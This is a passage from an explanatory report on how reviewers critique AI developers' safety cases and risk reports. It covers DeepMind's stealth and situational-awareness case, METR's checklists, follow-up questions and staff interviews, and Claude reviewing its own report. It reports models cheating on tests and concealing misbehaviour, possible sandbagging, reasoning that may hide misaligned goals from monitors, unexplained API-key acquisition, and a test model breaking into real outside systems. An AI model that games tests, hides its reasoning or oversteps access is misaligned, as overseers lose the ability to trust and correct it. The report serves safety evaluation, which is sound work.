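DeepMind justified the first step by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that passed through ordinary controls caused the harm without any stealth.

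CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls well short of what the reviewers had defined as severe harm, which was more than $1 billion in losses, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, which a company might be better at preventing, but it would then have to narrow its claim and provide evidence for the new version.

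The reviewers also checked the evidence DeepMind had cited. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence about human oversight, but the paper contained only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. For the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, DeepMind cited two sources as expert consensus. One of them also described failures that do not require situational awareness, which DeepMind left out. The reviewers found this omission by reading the source, without questioning anyone at DeepMind.

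#### The three counter-cases

Each of the three counter-cases argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. None argued that the model would in fact cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first objection was that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked a dangerous ability altogether. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. If a model had the ability but an even chance of failing each test independently, it would fail all eleven about once in two thousand attempts, but all three once in eight.

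The stealth tests had a similar problem, since only two of the five gave DeepMind's claim much support. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The reviewers also argued that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure rates of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. DeepMind could address the complaint about similar tests by writing more varied ones, but no number of tests would address this last objection, which would also count against every other safety case that relies mainly on behavioural tests.

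The second counter-case was against relying on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who checks the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. Models work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to review. Many copies of one model may share the same fault. People who supervise automated systems also tire and come to trust them too much. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

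The third counter-case is that testing a product can never be enough by itself. Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect assurance about the organisation, such as who controls changes made after the tests and who has the authority to stop a release. This is the weakest of the three as a criticism of the paper, since DeepMind may have had such arrangements without describing them in a research publication, but it is more useful as a list of questions to ask.

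#### Grading the evidence

Two of the reviewers graded the test results by asking, for each claim, whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without a certain ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 20% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a failure should be 83% confident that the model lacks the ability. But if the test covers so little of the ability that a model with it would fail 60% of the time, a failure justifies only 61% confidence.

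Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these, because they considered them too subjective. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| What DeepMind needed to show | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

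The bottom row of the table matters most for safety. The model's failures were real, but one would also expect them if the tests were too narrow or if the tools and memory around the model made it more capable. The two reviewers found that grading made them look at the evidence from several angles, but that the grades were not directly useful. The table is best read as a summary of expert opinion.

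### What the paper left open

Many of the reviewers' difficulties came from missing information, and a short conversation with DeepMind might have resolved several of them.

| What the reviewers could not tell | What they did instead | A question for DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the case had supported a real decision to use the model | Judged it as if it had | Who relied on this document, and for what? |
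| Whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Considered both | Which teams use the model, and what can it change? |
| What counted as severe harm | Chose their own threshold | What is the smallest incident your claim rules out? |
| Whether hazard analyses and a model of the system existed | Made their own | Can we see them? |
| When the case would stop being valid | Noted that DeepMind was working to improve some of the same abilities | What result would make you withdraw it? |

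The answer to the first question determines how serious the review's other criticisms are. DeepMind's safety case lacked the engineering documents that would accompany one for an aircraft. That is a minor fault if the safety case was a research exercise, but alarming if DeepMind used it to decide that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. The reviewers could not tell which from the company's safety framework or the document published with the model, though someone at DeepMind could have told them in a sentence. The document cited the safety case, but the framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

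Barrett and colleagues write that they found grounds for rejecting the case almost immediately and that, with closer contact, they could have rejected it early and requested the missing material before continuing. Instead they used part of their three months to build substitutes for documents that DeepMind may already have had.

Some of that effort was useful. The reviewers recommend that critics write their own analysis of how a system could cause harm before they see the developer's, because reading the developer's first would narrow their thinking. A reviewer with good access could therefore ask on the first day what the model is allowed to do, but read the company's hazard analysis only after finishing her own.

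The published review also does not show which objections DeepMind could have answered. In a second round, DeepMind might have supplied the missing threat modelling or admitted that it did not exist.

### Critics inside the company

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team had the access that DeepMind's reviewers lacked. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review of the company's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), and the team saw passages that were removed from the public version. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said the team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and in effect wrote a critique.

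The red team agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought that more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus. The stakes were low because the pilot report was practice and the company's policy did not yet require such a report. Agreement from colleagues would be harder to interpret if their objections could delay a product.

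Internal critics can ask for a log file and know whom to ask, but they may share assumptions with the people they are criticising. Barrett and colleagues value outside review partly because it can expose problems that internal teams have come to regard as normal. Anthropic's February 2026 report went through the company's own process, yet it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to the August report, as quoted by The Next Web. On those platforms, contractors had been using models without the bioweapon filters for months.

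### Critics that are AI models

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried giving the task to language models. *CoDefeater* (2024) used them on the safety cases of two systems, and the models found both known and unforeseen defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested an OpenAI model, now long outdated, on a similar task.

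A model can produce hundreds of objections in minutes, and someone then has to decide which ones matter. A false objection still takes up the developer's time, and a long list of weak ones can hide the one that would change the conclusion. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how to judge the quality of such objections automatically, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them.

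Anthropic went further in August 2026 and published a review of part of its risk report by one of the models that the report assessed. As The Next Web describes it, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. It asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything that the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

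- One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, although the argument relied on it, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

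Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway.

The third criticism is the most valuable to outsiders, because readers of the public report could not judge how important an incident was when it was entirely blacked out. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. The second criticism needed less access. As Mowshowitz notes, Claude's review cited other parts of the same report, including Anthropic's admission that misconfigured filters had let unwanted transcripts into its training data for several generations of models. A careful reader could have connected that admission with the argument it weakened.

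Claude was much faster than DeepMind's reviewers, who took four person-months, but the tasks were different. Claude compared a draft with Anthropic's records, while Barrett and colleagues tested whether an argument was sound. Claude's favourable remarks also deserve less weight than its criticisms. If the models were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, Claude might share the misalignment and have a reason to call the report faithful. Its criticisms are safer to use because Anthropic can check each one against its records.

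### Does a safety case encourage self-deception?

Some safety experts think that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias and that the polished result may reassure people who should be worried. Critics of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, made this complaint after a fatal accident. Buhl and colleagues report similar criticism from several researchers, including Leveson, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, but those who write them are open to confirmation bias too.

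Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company eager to release a model will find reasons to think it safe whether or not anyone writes them down. Writing them down lets a critic attack them. Leveson herself advised reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues adopted that approach to counter the bias of the people who write a safety case.

The DeepMind case gives some support to both sides. In writing out its argument, the company identified half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list, including the possibility that overseers would check models less closely than employees. Without the document, outsiders might never have learned of these doubts. But a biased author can admit to a problem without changing course, and DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

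Requiring an answer to each defeater would make this harder. The developer could refute it, fix the problem, or name the person who accepts the remaining risk and give that person's reasons. Someone who is neither an author nor a critic should then judge whether the answer is good enough, because people whose task is to refute an argument can become as attached to their objections as the authors are to their claims. If a critic insists that no amount of testing could be enough, the judge has to decide whether this is a reason to reject one safety case or to stop using models of that kind.

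## Checklists, follow-up questions and staff interviews

DeepMind's reviewers spent part of their three months working out things the company could have told them. Other evaluators have asked AI developers questions and received answers, through methods ranging from a form companies fill in for publication to private interviews with staff.

| Method | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
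| Public questionnaire | A company that lacks a basic policy or will not answer | Anything the form does not cover |
| Assurance checklist | An assumption that the company cannot confirm | A wrong answer given in good faith |
| Follow-up questions | An answer that nobody at the company had properly checked | A false account that the company keeps consistent |
| Private staff interviews | Employees who know that the official answer is wrong | A mistake that all the staff share |

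### A public questionnaire

Twice a year, a panel of outside experts grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathers some of the evidence through a survey about matters that companies seldom disclose. The July 2026 edition has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing policies, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on how companies use their models internally, and 9 on safety practices, frameworks and teams. In the previous edition, most questions were multiple choice, and the institute told companies to pick the option closest to their current practices and to keep any explanation short and factual (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

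A form like this takes little effort, and readers can compare the companies because they all get the same questions. Readers can also see which companies will not answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the 2026 survey, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Not responding can lower a company's grade only slightly, since participation is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades. Three of the four companies that did not respond failed overall, but they did badly in almost every area, so readers learned little more from their failure to respond.

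If the survey asked whether a company filters dangerous requests, Larch's company could truthfully tick "yes". A filter that misses only the contractors' tool fits "yes" better than "no", and nobody would ask a follow-up question. Companies can also prepare their answers, because the institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition to track progress.

### METR's checklist for GPT-5

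An assurance checklist is a list of assumptions that an evaluator asks the developer to confirm or deny in writing. METR introduced one in August 2025 for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In METR's tests, the model had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. METR considered this far short of what a model would need to pose the catastrophic risks being assessed.

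The result was reassuring only if the tests had measured the model's full ability. GPT-5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in that reasoning it sometimes noted that it was being tested and once correctly named the test. METR found no clear evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose, but it had not taken rigorous precautions against this. It also could not see how OpenAI had trained the model, so it asked the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarizes the exchange.

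| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead evaluators | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at deliberate underperformance or at sabotaging research | Its measured abilities fitted the trend for the computing power used in training, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume |
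| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the results, and no known techniques or internal tools would drastically improve the model's performance |

METR could not have established any of this by testing the model. The answers also put OpenAI on record, so anyone who later found contrary evidence could show that the company had been wrong. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer that the answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that the organisation withheld the details and exact wording of the checklist, so outsiders cannot judge how much trust the answers deserved.

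Several of the answers cover only what OpenAI knew. A company that has never looked for evidence against METR's results can truthfully write that it knows of none. An evaluator should therefore also ask what the company did to find out.

METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It added questions about whether OpenAI relied on the model for critical safety work and whether the model could perform security-critical tasks without human oversight. METR said it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true.

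One of the November answers warranted a follow-up question. In August, OpenAI had said that it knew of no techniques or tools that would drastically improve performance. In November, it said that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which doesn't make clear whether there were any. Another line in METR's summary still referred to GPT-5 instead of the new model. This may only be a slip, but a company that fills in the same form repeatedly can easily leave old answers in place.

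METR's autumn *Progress Report* (2025) says the GPT-5 evaluation inspired it to assess risk across the whole industry. This led to the pilot with four developers in early 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October. In June, OpenAI updated its answers to the pilot's questionnaire for an evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

In that evaluation, METR focused on the model's abilities because it thought catastrophic risk from current models was limited more by their abilities than by their alignment. But it was also concerned about future models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which gave METR (2026) some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. A future model that looked much cleaner might be better behaved or only better at escaping notice.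 METR wrote that evaluators cannot tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems, so a form could not settle the question.

### The checklist for Anthropic's pilot report

METR used a more detailed checklist when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, which covered the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR could not publish the company's answers, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the ten assumptions, which in simplified form were:

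1. Anthropic had not trained or altered the model in a way that would silently weaken its abilities in autonomous work or AI research.
2. The model had no surprising features that METR did not know about, such as a notepad shared between many copies.
3. It did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one piece of visible text and the next, where it could reason unseen.
4. Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly clear, faithful or innocent. In particular, training had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour.
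5. Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it.
6. Anthropic knew of no special reason to distrust the model's test results.
7. It had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for estimating how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.
8. METR had enough access and information to get results comparable to the best that anyone had seen inside the company.
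9. The model had no known abilities that depended on tools or settings METR lacked.
10. METR could read the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary.

For each assumption, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why. The fifth item avoids the weakness in OpenAI's published answers, because a company that had not looked for deliberate underperformance could not confirm that item. METR cannot ask about specific facts it has never heard of, and the seventh item partly makes up for this by asking the company to confirm that it has left out nothing essential. A company that then withholds something can no longer reply that nobody asked, although it can still argue about what "essential" means.

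METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. An engineer who knew an answer was wrong could then object, even if METR never thought to question it.

### What the follow-up questions revealed

The review ran from 20 August to 28 October 2025. METR read the checklist answers alongside an unredacted draft of the risk report and other internal material, then asked for more detail about five matters. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls.

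| What METR asked about | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| How the company checked the accuracy of its automated monitors | Evidence. METR considered testing the monitors itself, but its test data did not closely match the behaviour they looked for |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and what the company had done about it | Evidence |
| How the company calculated the growth in effective computing power between models | A little about the method at first, and more later. METR could not directly verify the estimates |
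| How far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | A correction to its earlier answer |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it | A statement that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

The question about training pressure produced the main finding. Staff and automated monitors read Claude's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop mentioning it. If it only stops mentioning it, innocent-looking reasoning would be much weaker evidence that the model was harmless.

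In its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. When METR announced its review, it said its questions had helped the company notice internal miscommunications about its training methods. Anthropic later published information about how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

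This counts as a catch for an audit because the answer revealed a new fact and changed the assessment. METR argued that a model under such pressure could learn not to put misaligned reasoning into words, so Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report's conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of METR's experience with earlier models. It also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on the reasoning of future models, and Anthropic suggested steps toward doing so.

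Without the follow-up, METR would have recorded Anthropic's wrong answer as an assurance. The next month, OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR did not verify this. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's answer was wrong, but Anthropic presumably believed its first answer too. Whoever fills in a checklist for a large company has to rely on colleagues' memories of work done months earlier, and a request for details gives that person a reason to check the records.

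### Private interviews

To check whether Anthropic had misrepresented anything, METR also asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately for one-to-one conversations.

An employee who has not seen the official answer cannot simply repeat it. If the employee contradicts it, at least one of the two accounts must be wrong, and the evaluator knows which claim to investigate. Because the evaluator can choose whom to contact, the company cannot limit the interviews to employees who are likely to support its answers.

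METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published its review, and that person's beliefs did not differ substantially from what Anthropic had written. This is reassuring about the areas that employee knew, but it is a weak check on the whole checklist. If an answer is false and one in five suitable employees knows it, interviewing one at random has a 20% chance of reaching someone who knows. Five interviews have a 67% chance and ten have 89%. An employee who knows must also be willing to contradict the company in front of an outsider.

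The interviews conflict with METR's request that employees be able to read the checklist answers. If more employees read the answers, they may spot more errors, but fewer will be left to interview, because interviewees must not have seen the answers. An evaluator could solve this by holding the interviews first and asking the company to share its answers with employees afterwards.

When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its current practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure because it was willing to look again and report what it found. A dishonest company could have found the same evidence and repeated that the pressure was negligible, and one interview probably would not have exposed the deception.

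### Fewer objections but the same verdict

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about one of Anthropic's claims without affecting the main conclusion. It found no critical issues, which it defined as those likely to affect that conclusion. Anthropic dealt with more objections than the drop in these totals suggests, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

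Two of the three remaining significant issues arose because Opus 4 might be able to hide things without spelling out a plan to do so. It might have learned to leave misaligned goals out of its reasoning, or to recognise tests without remarking on them. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR pointed out that the difficulty probably depended on the company's precautions, and that current models might conceivably manage such sabotage if there were none.

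Anthropic could resolve an objection by supplying evidence, correcting a claim or wording it more carefully. All three make the risk report more reliable, but describing a model more carefully does not make it safer. The falling number of issues therefore reflects improvements in the report. It would indicate lower risk only if some of the revisions had changed how Anthropic trained or monitored its models.

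### Two dozen questions about Opus 4.6

METR's review of the risk report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much quicker. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, METR sent an initial review on 25 February, and Anthropic delivered a revised report on 3 March. During those three weeks, METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, using a shared Slack channel and comments on the draft. Some points took several exchanges. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does not mention a checklist or private interviews.

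Some facts that emerged in this correspondence were missing from the risk report. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments, the simulated tasks in which Claude learns by earning rewards, for any that encouraged Claude to seek power. The company told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that staff had done a basic check of whether these looked more worrying than the rest. This information substantially reduced METR's uncertainty about the unscanned environments. Because of this and other details about the scans, METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor.

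Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, based on a test called SHADE-Arena. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed less well than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

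Other answers weakened Anthropic's argument. The company had reasoned that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. After Anthropic described the changes in scale and training, METR thought, partly because of its own test results, that the changes might be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong reassurance. Anthropic also gave METR more details about Opus 4.6's tendency to acquire API keys, the credentials that give software access to online services, and said this behaviour had no clear source.

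Many of Anthropic's answers resolved METR's objections. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why before treating this as evidence of good alignment. It dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause. METR had also suggested analysing whether the model put its reasoning into words when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped that objection too.

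In a third case, Anthropic mentioned a test of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice during testing. It considered the result unreliable because it had not managed to get the model's best performance, and left out the score. METR thought readers should have the score anyway. Anthropic confirmed that it was low and later added information to the report that settled the point.

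A reviewer with only the documents would have published all three objections. Asking questions therefore protected Anthropic from criticism it could answer, as well as exposing weaknesses. METR marked the issues it had dropped because of private correspondence, so readers can at least see where its opinion depends on answers they cannot read.

In response to Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and the one about the missing score. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of misalignment mainly in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, although misalignment could also arise in other stages of training. The other was the lack of a clear, preferably testable, statement of which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Several objections remained. METR still doubted that Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.6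 could not hide misaligned goals, and it criticised the company for relying on a survey of 16 staff to judge the model's abilities.

The answers and revisions did not change METR's overall verdict. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic, both in its review of the February draft and after the March revision, that the risk was very low but not negligible. The verdict may have been right from the start, in which case honest answers would not have overturned it. But it also depended on evidence from outside the correspondence, since METR wrote in both versions that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

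### The fourth incident

In January 2026, before METR's review began, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August. The test instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task.

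On 30 July, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed the three similar incidents that Mowshowitz cited in his critique. To publish quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It found the fourth incident there and disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

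The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that METR had asked about the January test. The company found the incident because it was preparing records for an outsider to read. Similarly, a request for details about training pressure had led Anthropic back to evidence that did not fit its first answer. Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth incident without METR. It also revised its explanation of the first three after further analysis of its own. In July it had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but by September it thought their reasoning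 had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

A direct question during the February review would probably not have exposed the January break-in. If METR had asked whether Opus 4.6 had ever gained unauthorised access to an outside system, Anthropic's staff could honestly have said that they knew of no such case. METR would have had to ask how the company would know of one, or request network records from tests that were supposed to run offline. In its October 2025 review, METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers, so that Anthropic's statements that it had found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

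Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents went further than the arrangements for the pilot review. It gave METR eight weeks, which the two organisations could agree to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also gave METR access to Anthropic's employees, who were allowed to share confidential information.

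## One evaluator's reviews with little and much access

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, once from a single document and once after eleven weeks inside the company. Most of these reviews examined the claim that Anthropic's models were not close to automating AI research. A model that could do this might help build a stronger successor, which could help build the next, and dangerous abilities could develop before anyone had prepared for them.

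### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research, in any field, was very low. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

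Anthropic had given a fuller account in the model's system card, where it reported that five of the 16 had at first rated the model more highly. It contacted those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to this procedure. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

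Contacting only the five would distort the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Some of them may well have misread the question, but some of the other eleven may also have misread it and underrated the model as a result, and Anthropic did not go back to them. Checking only the five answers could only lower the number of worrying ones.

Anthropic was questioning its own staff, and the questions made its evidence less reliable. An examiner trying to refute the claim would have been tempted to make the opposite mistake, questioning only the eleven rather than the five. A fair follow-up would have asked all 16 the same clarifying question.

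### What METR learned about the survey

On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the report. It contained the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster research. They could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also had the answers to more than two dozen questions from METR's March review of another Anthropic report on the same model.

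The questionnaire was too coarse to show that the risk was very low. The lowest chance an employee could give for the model's becoming a replacement within three months was "<50%", so estimates of 45% and 0.5% would have been recorded as the same answer. All 16 employees could have thought the chance was 40%, and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

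The survey's wording also hinted at the convenient answer. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", a safety level that calls for stricter precautions. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both problems minor, as it did the small number of respondents.

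Another problem emerged only in correspondence, when Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. The company had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR judged this a significant fault in how the report presented its evidence. The accurate result was that fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

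METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and in the end it rated its worry about pressure as minor. This was a sensible reading of the evidence it had, but Anthropic had both held the conversations and written the summaries. A private talk with each of the five would have been better evidence and, with so few people, would not have taken long.

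### A conclusion without adequate support

The argument had weaknesses that better survey questions would not have fixed. METR had learned from its own randomised trials on programmers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way for the danger to arise before a model could replace researchers entirely. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. And Anthropic had assumed without argument that AI research would be automated earlier than other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons.

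METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 separately, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The extra information from Anthropic, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards lower risk, but METR said it would still have needed the outside evidence to be convinced.

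Without that evidence, METR says, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical. An evaluator can be more lenient about a weak argument when separate evidence supports the conclusion. A model that a company uses only internally has no public record, so the developer's argument has to be good enough without one.

METR also prepared an updated review that accounted for two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. One would explain the missing answer, and the other would restore the word "modest", which the report had left out when describing the survey question. Neither correction would make the survey better evidence that the risk was very low.

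### Fewer tests, more of the company's word

By June, METR's own tests were also insufficient to establish an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on these results, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

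In its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) instead relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

As tests become less able to show what a model cannot do, an evaluator has to rely more on what the developer's staff say. One interview is a weak basis for this, as it was in METR's review of the pilot sabotage report.

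### Reading the internal report alone

The review of 20 October concerned a different claim, made in the August risk report, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could read passages that the public could not, but they had no staff to question and no data beyond what was in the document.

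Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because the company's safeguards or alignment training had persuaded them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. So they could not rule out that the models were misaligned, but they judged that such models would probably not yet manage to cause a catastrophe.

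Some of the withheld passages gave examples that made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could find this by reading alone, because the internal document was more candid than the public one. But the obvious next step was to ask Anthropic how often such failures had happened, how the company had noticed them, and whether it had fixed the monitors since. Without answers, a reviewer can't tell whether the examples are a handful of old mistakes or a sample of a much larger problem. Readers of the public report knew even less, since they had only the reviewers' word that the examples mattered.

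Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's feedback. By then, other METR staff had been inside Anthropic for more than two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal figures on staffing, employees' use of AI, and the computing power used for training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal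 models, and forecasts for a future model.

The access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR worked from records and from what people told it. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

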